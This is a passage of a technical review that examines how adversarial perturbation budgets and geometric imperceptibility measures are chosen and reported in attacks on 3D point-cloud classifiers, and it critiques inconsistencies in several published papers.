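For recognisability, the researchers would also need to know how often people name the clean objects correctly.

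Values of ε could run from 0.002, close to the limit of eyesight in the display described above, to 0.1. The share of correct choices should rise along an S-shaped curve, which researchers can fit with

$$P(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{2} + \left(\frac{1}{2} - \lambda\right)\left(1 - e^{-(\epsilon/a)^b}\right)$$

The parameter $a$ sets where the curve rises, $b$ sets how steeply, and $\lambda$ allows for careless mistakes on easy trials. Experimenters often take 75% correct as the threshold, but that is too lenient for a claim of imperceptibility. If people see the difference in a share $d$ of trials and guess in the rest, they answer correctly in $d + (1-d)/2$ of all trials. At 75% correct they saw the change in half the trials, and at 55% they saw it in one in ten. With made-up values of $a = 0.02$, $b = 2$ and no careless mistakes, the curve reaches 75% at ε = 0.017 and 55% at ε = 0.0065, so using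 55% as the limit cuts the budget by more than half.

Telling 55% from pure guessing takes a lot of data. With 1,000 independent trials at one value of ε, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Testing seven values would take 7,000 trials, or 234 people doing 30 trials each, which is about as many people as took part in the quality study. The study would actually need more trials than this, because answers from the same person or about the same object tend to be similar.

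The perturbations should come from the attacks that the budget is meant to limit. Random jitter of the same maximum size would be a useful comparison, but its threshold could differ because PGD's sign steps push points towards the corners of their cubes. Researchers should test both plain tables and potted plants and report a threshold for each. If people noticed changes above 0.005 on tables and above 0.03 on plants, a budget set at the average, about 0.018, would allow noticeable changes to tables. Participants should also have time to look and a reward for correct answers, given what Gilmer and colleagues say about time and motivation.

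*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, has each participant rate 50 real and 50 modified images on a scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". Participants also rate a few obviously altered images, which help identify anyone who isn't paying attention. Images are selected at random, so a participant may not see both versions of the same image. The ratings of real images provide a baseline, which Gao and colleagues' study lacks. The same design would work for measuring how suspicious point clouds look, and researchers could compare the ratings with the forced-choice results by counting how often an altered cloud is rated more suspicious than a clean one.

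The resulting threshold would apply only to the display conditions used to measure it, so changes that go unnoticed when the object is drawn 25 cm high could become visible when someone zooms in.

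## How published budgets were chosen and how results depend on them

Researchers chose the budgets below by looking at pictures, checking when an attack succeeded, or reusing an earlier number, not by running an experiment like the one just described. The budgets range from 0.02 to 0.55, a factor of more than 27, even though all of the papers test on ModelNet40 and describe adversarial perturbations as imperceptible.

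### Seven values from five papers

In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, Ji, Wang and colleagues ran 11 attacks against eight networks and needed a single perturbation limit for all the attacks that shift points.

The last column gives the farthest that each budget lets a point move on the example table from earlier, which is 1.2 m long and has a radius of 81 cm. It assumes that the program scales the object to a sphere of radius 1. Under a per-coordinate bound, this distance is from the point's original position to a corner of the cube it may move within.

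| Source | Year | ε | Bound | Normalisation | Stated reason | Farthest move on the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamdi and colleagues | 2019 | 0.18 | Per-coordinate | Not in the main text | The attack on DGCNN reaches maximum success | 25 cm |
| Hamdi and colleagues | 2019 | 0.45 | Per-coordinate | Not in the main text | Midway through the rest of the tested range | 63 cm |
| Sun and colleagues | 2020 | 0.05 | Per-coordinate | −1 to 1 | Objects still recognisable in pictures | 7 cm |
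| Liu and Hu | 2021 | 0.02 | Per-point, along the normal | Sphere of radius 1 | Trade-off between success and appearance | 1.6 cm |
| Ji and colleagues, attacks | 2023 | 0.16 | Per-coordinate | Not in the main text | Same limit for every attack | 23 cm |
| Ji and colleagues, training | 2023 | 0.20 | Per-coordinate | Not in the main text | None | 28 cm |
| Nampoothiry and colleagues | 2026 | 0.55 | Per-point | Not in the main text | Same value as HiT-ADV | 45 cm |

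The type of bound affects how the budgets rank, since a per-coordinate budget of 0.45 lets a point travel farther than a per-point budget of 0.55. The missing normalisations also matter. If the benchmark's clouds filled a cube with sides of length 1 instead of a sphere of radius 1, a budget of 0.16 would let a point on the table move 33 cm instead of 23 cm.

When the range from −1 to 1 is scaled to an image's 255 levels, a budget of 0.02 equals between two and three levels, 0.05 about six, 0.16 about 20, and 0.55 about 70. These conversions only show how far some of the budgets are from the image convention that inspired them.

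Ji and colleagues give no source for 0.16. They may have taken it from Huang and colleagues, whose SI-Adv attack is in their benchmark and clips each coordinate at the same value. Sun and colleagues also use 0.16, but as one of three caps on the root-mean-square change per coordinate in their l2 attacks, following an earlier evaluation of GvG-PointNet++. A value chosen to cap the root-mean-square change isn't necessarily suitable as a bound on each coordinate.

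### Choosing by eye

The pictures that Sun and colleagues rely on suggest that objects stay recognisable at ε = 0.05. They don't show that 0.075, which the researchers also tested, is too large, so they don't justify a limit of 0.05 over a higher one. Setting a limit this way would require raising ε until viewers start to name the objects wrongly, then staying below that value. The viewers, unlike the people who made the pictures, should not know in advance what the objects are.

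Sun and colleagues also trained and tested networks at 0.05 on ScanObjectNN, a collection of objects scanned in real scenes, where parts of many objects are hidden. They found that people could not recognise some of the clean clouds, so the recognisability criterion cannot be used to choose a budget for those objects.

### Choosing from a trade-off

Liu and Hu tried perturbation widths from 0.01 to 0.05 for ITA, their attack on PointNet. At 0.01, the attack succeeded on 93% of objects, and they describe its output as "perfectly imperceptible to humans". At 0.02, it succeeded on all of them. The point clouds became messier as the width grew, so Liu and Hu chose 0.02.

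This is the best reason in the table because it compares several values and takes appearance into account. But only the success rate is given as a number, and the final choice is based on it. The chosen width is the smallest one tested at which the attack never failed. Someone who cared more about appearance could choose 0.01 from the same results and accept failure on 7% of objects.

The chosen budget also depends on the network. Liu and Hu found that fooling PointNet++ and DGCNN required larger perturbations than fooling PointNet. Repeating the procedure on one of those networks could therefore give a larger budget, even though viewers' ability to notice changes would be the same.

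### Choosing by attack success

Hamdi and colleagues tested budgets from 0 to 0.75. They chose that range because it let the attacks reach 100% success on the network under attack and made it possible for the perturbations to fool other networks. They reported detailed results at 0.18, where they say the attack on DGCNN reaches its maximum, and at 0.45, which they chose arbitrarily.

The results in the AdvPC paper only partly fit its reason for choosing 0.18. The two older attacks used for comparison succeeded on 100% and 99.6% of objects at 0.18 and did no better at 0.45, but the AdvPC attack's success rate rose from 94.8% to 97.2%.

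A deeper problem with using attack success to set the budget is that a more robust network gets a looser limit, when a robustness test is supposed to measure how far points must move before the classifier fails. For example, DGCNN can be defended with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each cloud and rebuilds it to remove unnatural changes. Against this defence, AdvPC succeeded on only 17.2% of objects at ε = 0.18 and 21.2% at ε = 0.45, so a researcher applying the same rule would have to keep raising ε, perhaps until the objects were unrecognizable.

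A budget chosen so that attacks succeed is still useful for comparing them, as long as nobody presents it as a limit on how visible the changes are. Hamdi and colleagues defend their hard cap mainly as a way to compare attacks fairly.

### Choosing by precedent

Ji and colleagues apply 0.16 to every shifting attack, also for the sake of fair comparison. They complain that results from earlier papers are hard to compare because the datasets, budgets and measures were very different. Using any common budget solves part of that problem.

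Attacks with the same cap can differ in how far they move points and in how visible the changes are. In the benchmark, PointNet without a defence kept 34.3% accuracy under PGD and 85.6% under the attack by Xiang and colleagues, both with a cap of 0.16. PGD tends to push points to the edge of the allowed region, while the other attack penalises displacement and may stop well short of the edge. Part of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from how far the points moved.

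Nampoothiry and colleagues set the cap for their attack, Topo-ADV, at 0.55 because HiT-ADV used that value. HiT-ADV moves neighbouring points almost together, whereas Topo-ADV slides each point within its own tangent plane and only discourages neighbours from moving differently. HiT-ADV's use of 0.55 is therefore weak evidence of how noticeable Topo-ADV's changes will be at the same cap.

Topo-ADV also states that the cap "guarantees that no point undergoes excessive movement". On the example table, a cap of 0.55 would let a point drop 45 cm from a top that stands 75 cm above the floor. If Topo-ADV's results look natural, something other than this cap must be the reason.

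Researchers looked at the altered objects only when choosing the budgets of 0.05 and 0.02, and both times they relied on their own judgement of pictures. They chose the other budgets to make the attack succeed, to compare methods equally, or to follow an earlier paper.

### How accuracy falls as the budget grows

Sun and colleagues tested several networks with 200-step PGD at four budgets, including an ordinary PointNet, the same PointNet behind DUP-Net, and GvG-PointNet++. DUP-Net is a defence that deletes outliers and then adds points to fill in the surface. GvG-PointNet++ is the defended network that relies on predictions of the object's centre. The table gives adversarial accuracy.

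| Network and attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 7.1% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| PointNet behind DUP-Net | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| GvG-PointNet++, usual loss | 30.6% | 21.4% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| GvG-PointNet++, attack on the centre predictions | 17.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PointNet classified 88.3% of the clean objects correctly. A budget of 0.01, which is 8 mm on the example table, was enough to make it misclassify about 92% of those. Raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered its accuracy by only another 5.8 percentage points, so nearly all of the drop occurred between 0 and 0.01, the smallest budget tested.

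DUP-Net gave no protection even at a budget of 0.01. Displacements that small relative to the usual gaps between points create few outliers for its filter to delete, so a smaller budget makes the perturbation harder for this defence to remove. GvG-PointNet++ did better at 0.01, with 17.9% accuracy under the stronger attack, but at 0.05 that attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Someone who saw only the results at 0.05 would conclude that GvG-PointNet++ was no more robust than PointNet.

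Liu and Hu measured the success rates of four attacks on PointNet under the same cap. They attacked 250 objects that PointNet normally classifies correctly, and counted an attack as successful only if PointNet output the wrong label chosen in advance. The cap limits movement along the normal for ITA, and is the radius of a ball around each point for the other three attacks.

| Attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.05 |
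|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42% | 67% | 82% | 91% | 98% |
| 3D-ADV (Xiang and colleagues) | 13% | 24% | 45% | 61% | 73% |
| GeoA3 (Wen and colleagues) | 79% | 88% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| ITA | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The success rates of FGSM, GeoA3 and ITA are within two percentage points of one another at a budget of 0.05, but at 0.01 ITA succeeds more than twice as often as FGSM. A comparison at 0.05 alone would not show that difference, and one at 0.16 might not show the weakness of 3D-ADV either.

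The cap in the 3D-ADV row may not limit how far the object's original points move. In another comparison, Liu and Hu say that their version of this attack adds points near the object instead of moving existing ones. If they used the same version here, the cap must limit something else, perhaps how far each added point may move from where it started.

An attack's success rate at a given ε depends on how well it searches for perturbations as well as on the budget. ITA has a high success rate at ε = 0.01 even though it can move each point only inwards or outwards. The other attacks can move points in any direction, so every perturbation available to ITA is also available to them. They could have succeeded at least as often, but they failed to find the right perturbations.

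### Budgets that the attack doesn't use up

Nampoothiry and colleagues tested Topo-ADV on PointNet with three perturbation caps. The attack succeeded 99.86% of the time at 0.55, 99.90% at 0.75 and 99.95% at 1.0. If they attacked all 2,468 test objects, raising the cap from 0.55 to 1.0 added only about two successes. Their measures of curvature change and of how evenly the points are spread also stayed almost the same. This suggests that the attack did not use the larger caps, because doing so should have noticeably changed at least one of those measures.

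The cap seems to have had almost no effect, and the design of the attack suggests why:

- **Small steps.** Each step moves a point by 0.001 times the gradient, and each run has at most 300 steps. To travel 0.55, a point would need an average gradient of about 1.8 that kept the same direction throughout the run. To travel 1.0, it would need 3.3.
- **Early stopping.** The run ends once the classifier gives a stable wrong answer, and PointNet seldom holds out for long. With only 100 steps and no restarts, the attack still succeeded on 99.04% of objects.
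- **Penalties.** The loss penalises distance from the original cloud as well as the changes in local shape mentioned earlier.

The experiments don't separate these effects. When Nampoothiry and colleagues removed the geometric penalties, success fell slightly, to 99.09%, so the penalties weren't preventing successes. The penalties may still have kept displacements small, but they reported only success rates for this ablation.

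Another figure suggests that Topo-ADV used little of its allowed budget. In a comparison with the attack by Pang and colleagues, Topo-ADV has an L2 distance of 0.54. If this is the norm over a whole cloud, averaged across clouds, then no point in a cloud with that norm can have moved farther than 0.54, and a point could have moved that far only if every other point stayed still.

Nampoothiry and colleagues conclude that the attack works under "relatively small displacement constraints". Their results show that it doesn't need a cap above 0.55, but they would have to test smaller caps to find the smallest one that works. It would also help to report the largest displacement in each cloud. If that were 0.1 for nearly every object, they could lower the cap to 0.1 with almost no effect on the attack, and readers would have a much better idea of what the perturbations look like.

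The two older attacks in Hamdi and colleagues' experiments also seem to have stayed within the cap, since both penalise displacement and their success on DGCNN was the same with a cap of 0.45 as with 0.18. When Liu and Hu removed ITA's cap of 0.02, its average perturbation norm on PointNet rose only from 0.144 to 0.172. If those are norms over the whole cloud, the root-mean-square displacement per point was 0.0045 with the cap and 0.0054 without it, so most points were probably well within the cap when it applied. But the cap must have mattered for a few difficult objects, since halving it to 0.01 reduced success to 93%.

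Sun and colleagues made the step size proportional to ε so that PGD could reach the edge of the allowed region at every budget. Without this scaling, results may stay flat as ε grows only because the attack's steps are too small to reach that edge.

### When a larger budget makes an attack weaker

Actual attacks sometimes succeed less often as ε grows, although the best possible attack never gets worse, because a larger budget still allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. In Hamdi and colleagues' experiments on DGCNN, AdvPC's success rate fell from 36.8% at ε = 0.18 to 32.0% at ε = 0.45 with an outlier filter as the defence, and from 43.6% to 37.2% with DUP-Net.

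A likely explanation is that AdvPC was not optimized against the filter, so the larger budget let it move some points farther from the surface, where they were easier to filter out. When the defence instead deleted points at random, the larger budget raised the attack's success rate from 80.0% to 85.6%.

The effect on other networks was also mixed. Perturbations that AdvPC made on DGCNN fooled PointNet on 19.6% of objects at a budget of 0.18 and 32.8% at 0.45. Perturbations made on PointNet fooled DGCNN on 22.4% of objects at 0.18 and 20.4% at 0.45. The test used 250 objects, so this decrease amounts to five objects and may be chance.

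### Training at one budget and testing at another

Sun and colleagues used a budget of 0.05 for both adversarial training and testing. PointNet's max pooling passes the gradient for each feature to a single point, so the network learns nothing about that feature from the other 1,023. To find out whether this makes adversarial training less effective, they compared max pooling with other ways of combining the points, including their own method, DeepSym, which sorts the values of each feature and feeds the sorted list through a small network.

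| How PointNet combines the points | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| FSPool, a weighted sum of sorted values | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

These networks were trained against seven-step PGD. With 20 steps in training, accuracy was 47.0% for DeepSym and about 18.5% for max pooling. Accuracy at the same training and test perturbation budget therefore ranged from 7.5% to 47.0%, depending on the network's design and the number of PGD steps used in training.

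Accuracy at a given budget also depends on the attack used for testing. At a budget of 0.05, the version with max pooling kept 72.8% accuracy under single-step FGSM, 53.4% under an evolutionary attack that could only query the network, and 16.1% under 200-step PGD. A paper that reported only the FGSM result would make the network look more than four times as robust as it was under PGD.

A result at 0.05 also limits what accuracy can be at other budgets, because the best possible attack never gets weaker as ε grows. If PGD came close to the best attack on DeepSym, the network's accuracy under the best attack is roughly 47% or higher at 0.02 and at most 47% at 0.16. The result doesn't show how fast accuracy falls beyond 0.05. Sun and colleagues also tested their networks at other budgets and found that DeepSym still outperformed the alternatives.

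Ji and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.20 and tested with 0.16, so the test perturbations stay within the range covered in training. Their hybrid training mixes clean objects with objects attacked by adding 200 points, by removing 300, or by PGD. The table gives accuracy under PGD and under L3A, an attack designed to avoid getting stuck at poor solutions.

| Network | PGD, no defence | PGD, hybrid training | L3A, no defence | L3A, hybrid training |
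|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 34.3% | 80.2% | 45.4% | 50.3% |
| PointNet++ | 15.6% | 77.4% | 44.9% | 57.7% |
| DGCNN | 19.0% | 81.4% | 57.3% | 61.1% |
| PointConv | 9.8% | 80.1% | 47.6% | 57.4% |

Accuracy under PGD rose by 46 to 70 percentage points, but under L3A it rose by only 4 to 13. Both attacks had the same cap of 0.16, which is well inside the training budget. The networks had learned to resist PGD's perturbations much better than other perturbations of the same maximum size. (The benchmark covers four more networks, but several of their hybrid-training results are identical to those for another defence, which suggests a copying error.)

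Hamdi and colleagues trained networks on examples from the attack by Xiang and colleagues. At a budget of 0.18, that attack then succeeded on only 7.2% of objects against DGCNN, while AdvPC succeeded on 39.6%. Describing this network as robust at 0.18 is therefore accurate only if the description names the attack.

Results also depend on the attacker's access to the network. An undefended PointNet kept 34.3% accuracy under PGD at 0.16 in the benchmark, but 0% at 0.075 in Sun and colleagues' tests. The larger budget did less damage because Ji and colleagues made the perturbations on a separate PointNet, while Sun and colleagues used the tested network's own gradients. The 80% accuracy after hybrid training therefore describes resistance to perturbations made on a different network, and an attacker who had the trained network could probably reduce it much further.

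### Certified radii

Verification methods are used to prove that a network classifies an object correctly under every perturbation up to ε. A failed attack can't prove this, because a better attack might succeed. A verification method calculates how far each value inside the network could change under these perturbations. If the correct category still scores highest in the worst case, the method certifies the object at ε, and the largest ε it can certify is the object's certified radius. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, so the certified radius tends to be smaller than the distance at which the classifier fails.

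A PGD attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and verification gives a lower bound, which an attack can't provide, so the gap between them shows how much remains unknown. Sun and colleagues dismiss certified methods because these often give only a lower bound on robustness, which they consider unhelpful in real-world contexts.

Attack results also limit how many objects any correct verification method could certify. PGD left PointNet with 7.1% accuracy at 0.01, so no method could certify more than 7.1% of the test objects for that network at that budget. The limit falls to 1.3% at 0.05 and to zero at 0.075 and above. About 93% of the objects must therefore have a certified radius below 0.01, while the budgets in the table of published values are all at least 0.02 and go up to 0.55.

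Adversarial training raises the upper limit on what can be certified. At a budget of 0.05, the limit is 16.1% for the PointNet with max pooling and 47.0% for DeepSym with the longer training. How much of that a method could certify depends on how tightly it bounds the values throughout the network.

Some robustness guarantees don't use ε. Sun and colleagues describe PointGuard, a defence that certifies robustness to a limited number of modified points, so its guarantee can't be converted into an l-infinity radius. An l-infinity attack with ε = 0.01 can move all 1,024 points in a cloud slightly, which exceeds any limit below 1,024, even though a viewer might see no difference.

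### Why a curve tells more than one value

Let $r(X)$ be the smallest budget at which a given attack fools the classifier on object $X$. If the attack also works at every larger budget, its success rate at ε is the share of objects for which $r(X)$ is no larger than ε:

$$S(\epsilon) = P\left(r(X) \le \epsilon\right)$$

A single published success rate is one point on the curve of success rate against ε. A rate close to 100% shows that nearly all the objects fail somewhere below ε, but not how far below. For example, PointNet's accuracy is 1.3% at ε = 0.05, but the results at 0.01 show that it fails on most objects at less than a fifth of that budget.

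Researchers can use a curve of success rate against budget to compare how large a budget each attack needs. Linear interpolation between Liu and Hu's results for PointNet suggests that FGSM reaches 50% success at a budget of about 0.013 and 3D-ADV at about 0.033, so FGSM needs about 40% of the budget that 3D-ADV does. GeoA3 and ITA reach 50% success somewhere below 0.01, and finding where would require testing smaller budgets.

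The shape of the curve also reveals problems with the test. If the success rate hardly changes over a wide range, either the attack already succeeds on almost every object or it isn't using the larger budget. If the success rate falls as ε grows, the attack is failing to find perturbations that were already allowed at a smaller budget. These cases are easier to tell apart if researchers also plot the largest displacement the attack made.

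Averaging attack success over a range of budgets hides much of how success depends on the budget. Hamdi and colleagues average over their whole range to compare how well attacks carry over to other networks, and report 24.9% for AdvPC, 11.5% for the attack by Xiang and colleagues and 8.9% for another older attack. If their test values are evenly spaced from 0 to 0.75, about three quarters of the averaged results come from budgets above 0.18, where a change is most likely to be obvious.

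A curve also lets people who disagree about which changes are acceptable find the result for their own budget. An engineer who trusts a scanner to within 1 cm can use each object's size to convert that distance to normalised units, then read off the result. A researcher who uses a different normalisation can do the same, at least roughly.

The tested budgets should be closest together where the classifier starts to fail. For an undefended PointNet, budgets such as 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 would be more informative than 0.16, 0.18 and 0.45, and would cover the range in which people might not notice the change. In the made-up example from the previous section, viewers saw the difference in one trial in ten at 0.0065. If a real study found a similar threshold, the results above would not show how PointNet performs below it, because the smallest budget anyone tested was 0.01.

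## Geometric measures used beside or instead of the bound

A budget limits how far points may move but doesn't describe the shape that results. Researchers therefore report other measures of the difference between the original and perturbed clouds, and many attacks use these measures as penalties. Each measure responds to a particular kind of visible damage, such as stray points or a rough surface, and may miss others. Published scores are hard to compare because papers use the same name for different formulas.

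### Five measures and the damage they target

Let $P$ be the original cloud and $P'$ the perturbed one, each with $n$ points. Chamfer and Hausdorff distance both use the distance from a point $a$ to the nearest point of a cloud $B$:

$$d(a, B) = \min_{b \in B} \|a - b\|_2$$

The Chamfer distance averages these distances, so it rises when many points drift away from the original cloud. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* squares them and adds the averages for both directions:

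$$D_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p' \in P'} d(p', P)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p \in P} d(p, P')^2$$

The second sum is needed to detect areas of the original cloud that have lost their points. If an attacker moved all 1,024 points to the position of one original point, the first sum would be zero, because every perturbed point would coincide with an original.

The Hausdorff distance takes the largest of the nearest-point distances instead of the average, so it responds to a single outlier:

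$$D_H = \max\left\{\max_{p' \in P'} d(p', P),\ \max_{p \in P} d(p, P')\right\}$$

Wen and colleagues included the Hausdorff distance in GeoA3 because a few outliers barely change the Chamfer distance. Their version squares the distance and measures only from the perturbed cloud to the original.

The neighbour-distance (KNN) loss looks for isolated points. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Eidos*, present an attack that can minimise several measures, and they write this one as

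$$D_{KNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[d_i > \mu + \gamma\sigma], \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \in N_i}\|p'_i - q\|_2^2$$

Here $N_i$ holds the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $i$ in the perturbed cloud, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ keeps only the points whose neighbours are unusually far away. The formula doesn't use the original cloud, so the score measures how natural the perturbed cloud looks, not how much it changed. A clean cloud can also score above zero, because random sampling leaves some points in sparse areas.

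Curvature measures target roughness. Both common versions start from

$$\kappa(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \in N_p}\left|\left\langle \frac{q-p}{\|q-p\|_2},\, n_p\right\rangle\right|$$

where $n_p$ is the surface normal at $p$. This is zero on a flat surface and grows as the neighbours rise above or sink below the tangent plane. Wen and colleagues compare κ at each perturbed point with κ at the nearest original point, and average the squared differences.

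Lou and colleagues instead take the standard deviation of κ among each point's neighbours, $C_{std}$, and measure how much it changed. They call the result the curvature standard deviation distance:

$$CSD = \|C_{std}(P) - C_{std}(P')\|_2$$

Comparing the standard deviation of the curvature measure κ in each neighbourhood before and after the perturbation checks whether smooth areas stayed smooth and complicated areas stayed complicated, but it responds weakly to uniform roughness. If neighbouring points on the sphere move 0.05 in opposite directions and κ counts only the closest neighbours, κ rises from 0.06 to about 0.71 at the tips and 0.63 in the pits. The standard deviation is still only about 0.04 in a neighbourhood with equal numbers of tips and pits.

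Uniformity measures target clumps and bare patches. Wen and colleagues adapted theirs from PU-GAN, a network that adds points to sparse clouds:

$$D_U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i A_i B_i, \qquad A_i = \frac{(m_i - M)^2}{M}, \qquad B_i = \frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j \frac{(s_{ij} - s_i)^2}{s_i}$$

The program places a small ball of radius $r$ around each point and counts the $m_i$ points inside it. $A_i$ compares that count with the expected count, $M = nr^2/R^2$, where $R$ is the radius of a ball around the object. $B_i$ compares $s_{ij}$, each point's distance to its nearest neighbour in the small ball, with $s_i$, the spacing the same number of points would have if spread evenly.

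Because the formula multiplies the two comparisons, a ball with exactly the expected number of points adds nothing to the score, even if those points are tightly clumped. The expected number also assumes that the surface has the same area as a flat disc of radius $R$. On a sphere of radius 1, the expected number is four times too high, so even a clean, randomly sampled sphere can score badly. Wen and colleagues follow PU-GAN in adjusting $R$, so scores from two programs may not be comparable.

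### What the budget guarantees about these measures

A per-point budget also caps the Hausdorff distance. Each perturbed point $p'_i$ has at least one original point within ε, namely its own starting position $p_i$. The nearest original point can't be farther away than that, so

$$d(p'_i, P) \le \|p'_i - p_i\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

The same argument in the other direction gives $d(p_i, P') \le \epsilon$. No nearest-point distance exceeds ε, so $D_H \le \epsilon$. If a paper squares the distance, the cap is ε². Under a per-coordinate budget, the caps are $\sqrt{3}\,\epsilon$ and $3\epsilon^2$.

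A per-coordinate budget lets a point move farther than the cap in total, and this happens in published results. Zhang and colleagues ran SI-Adv, which slides points along the surface, with its usual per-coordinate cap of 0.16. On PointNet, its squared Hausdorff distance averaged 0.0425, well above 0.16² = 0.0256. Some points must therefore have ended up more than 0.16 from every original point, which a per-point budget of 0.16 would have prevented.

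A low Hausdorff distance doesn't guarantee small displacements, because a point may move far and land near a different original point. This seems to have happened in the Eidos experiments when GeoA3 attacked DGCNN. The average l2 norm over the whole cloud was 19.5, equivalent to moving all 1,024 points by 0.61. Yet the average squared Hausdorff distance was 0.0046, so perturbed points typically stayed within about 0.07 of some original point. Either the points moved far along the surface or the program changed their order, and an l-infinity check would reject the result either way.

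A low Chamfer distance does not guarantee that a perturbation is imperceptible, because averaging can hide a large change to a single point. If one point out of 1,024 moves 0.5 straight away from the surface, the average distance from the perturbed cloud to the original rises by only 0.5/1024, or about 0.0005. Moving every point invisibly outwards by 0.0005 would raise it by the same amount. Squaring the distances gives the outlier more weight, but it still adds only as much as moving every point by 0.016.

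### Four formulas with one name

Ji and colleagues average the squared distances in one direction, from the perturbed cloud to the original. Topo-ADV (Nampoothiry and colleagues) sums the average unsquared distances in both directions. *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (Kim, Hua and colleagues, 2020) uses the larger of those two averages. Its attack tries to move as few points as possible. The table applies each formula to the sphere of radius 1 with 1,024 evenly spaced points.

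| Chamfer formula | Used by | All points 0.05 outwards | One point 0.5 outwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, one direction | Ji and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues (Eidos) | 0.0025 | 0.00024 |
| Squared, sum of both directions | Wen and colleagues | 0.005 | 0.00026 |
| Unsquared, larger direction | Kim and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.00049 |
| Unsquared, sum of both directions | Nampoothiry and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.0006 |

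For the enlarged sphere, the formula in Topo-ADV gives a result 40 times as large as the one used by Ji and colleagues. For the single outlier the ratio is only about 2.5, so no fixed factor converts one formula's results into the other's. All four formulas also give a value at least nine times as large for the enlargement, which a viewer couldn't notice, as for the conspicuous outlier. The Hausdorff distance is larger for the outlier, at 0.5 compared with 0.05 for the enlargement.

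Papers also define the Hausdorff distance differently. Kim and colleagues measure it in both directions without squaring the distances, while Zhang and colleagues measure it in one direction and square the result. Ji and colleagues describe the usual nearest-point measure, but their formula doesn't match. As printed, it would give about 4 for an unaltered sphere of radius 1.

### Topo-ADV's scores

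On ModelNet40, Nampoothiry and colleagues report a Chamfer distance of 0.0024 and a Hausdorff distance of 0.23. If the clouds fit a sphere of radius 1, these correspond to about 2 mm and 19 cm on the example table, which has a radius of 81 cm. The two results are compatible because, with 1,024 points, one point 0.23 from its nearest original adds only 0.0002 to the average in one direction. The Chamfer distance therefore allows about ten such points. Topo-ADV's l2 distance of 0.54, if it is the norm over the whole cloud, allows five. A few stray points could be plainly visible even when the average distance is low.

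Nampoothiry and colleagues compare these scores with a Chamfer distance of 0.32, a Hausdorff distance of 0.36 and a norm of 0.22 for the attack by Pang and colleagues, and conclude that Topo-ADV preserves the surface far better. Those three values can't all follow the definitions that fit Topo-ADV's scores. When an attack only shifts points, the Hausdorff distance can't exceed the largest displacement, which can't exceed the norm over the whole cloud, yet 0.36 is larger than 0.22. For 1,024 points, a norm of 0.22 also limits the unsquared two-way Chamfer distance to $2 \times 0.22/\sqrt{1024}$, or about 0.014, far below the reported 0.32.

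The scores for Pang and colleagues' attack would make sense if 0.22 were the average distance each point moved. Topo-ADV's scores would not make sense if 0.54 were the same kind of average, because points that had moved that far on average would be very unlikely to lie about 0.001 from an original point. Someone would need to recompute both sets of scores from the point clouds before accepting the 130-fold improvement in Chamfer distance.

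Topo-ADV's uniformity and curvature scores also conflict. The table shows results on ModelNet40, where lower is better in every column.

| Attack | Uniformity, PointNet | CSD, PointNet | Uniformity, DGCNN | CSD, DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiT-ADV | 0.2883 | 0.47 | 0.2867 | 0.19 |
| 3D-ADV | 0.2965 | 0.95 | 0.2919 | 1.02 |
| SI-Adv | 0.3059 | 1.46 | 0.5557 | 2.32 |
| Topo-ADV | 0.0121 | 1.23 | 0.0137 | 2.85 |

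Of 11 attacks on DGCNN, Topo-ADV has the best uniformity score and the second-worst curvature score. Its curvature deviation is about 15 times that of HiT-ADV, though Nampoothiry and colleagues describe it as "slightly higher". On ShapeNet Part, another collection of CAD models, Topo-ADV has the worst curvature score of the 11 attacks on DGCNN.

The 23.83-fold uniformity gain that Nampoothiry and colleagues report on PointNet is doubtful. Their results for the ten other attacks match those in Lou and colleagues' paper to the last digit, for both networks and both datasets, so they apparently copied them and computed only the Topo-ADV scores. Both papers cite PU-GAN for the measure, but neither gives the formula or the radii in its main text. Lou and colleagues seem to compute it from the perturbed cloud alone, whereas Nampoothiry and colleagues call it a distance, which suggests that they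 compare the perturbed cloud with the clean one.

The scores also suggest a difference in method. On PointNet, the ten other attacks all score between 0.288 and 0.381, even though they move points in very different ways. This would make sense if the clean clouds scored only a little below 0.29. To reach 0.012 on the same scale, Topo-ADV would then have to space the points much more evenly than in the clean clouds, and nothing in its loss directly rewards even spacing. Running both programs on the same clean clouds would settle this. If one gave about 0.28 and the other about 0.01, the reported gain would come from the difference in calculation.

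### Attacks that score well on what they minimise

An attack usually does well on a measure that it uses as a penalty, so a good score on that measure is weak evidence that people won't notice the change. Of the ten attacks that Lou and colleagues compared, one that penalises neighbour distance has the best neighbour-distance score on ModelNet40 for both networks. But its uniformity is second-worst on both, and its curvature deviation is the worst on DGCNN. HiT-ADV's advantage in curvature deviation is similarly weak evidence, because one of its penalties uses the same standard deviation of curvature that CSD compares.

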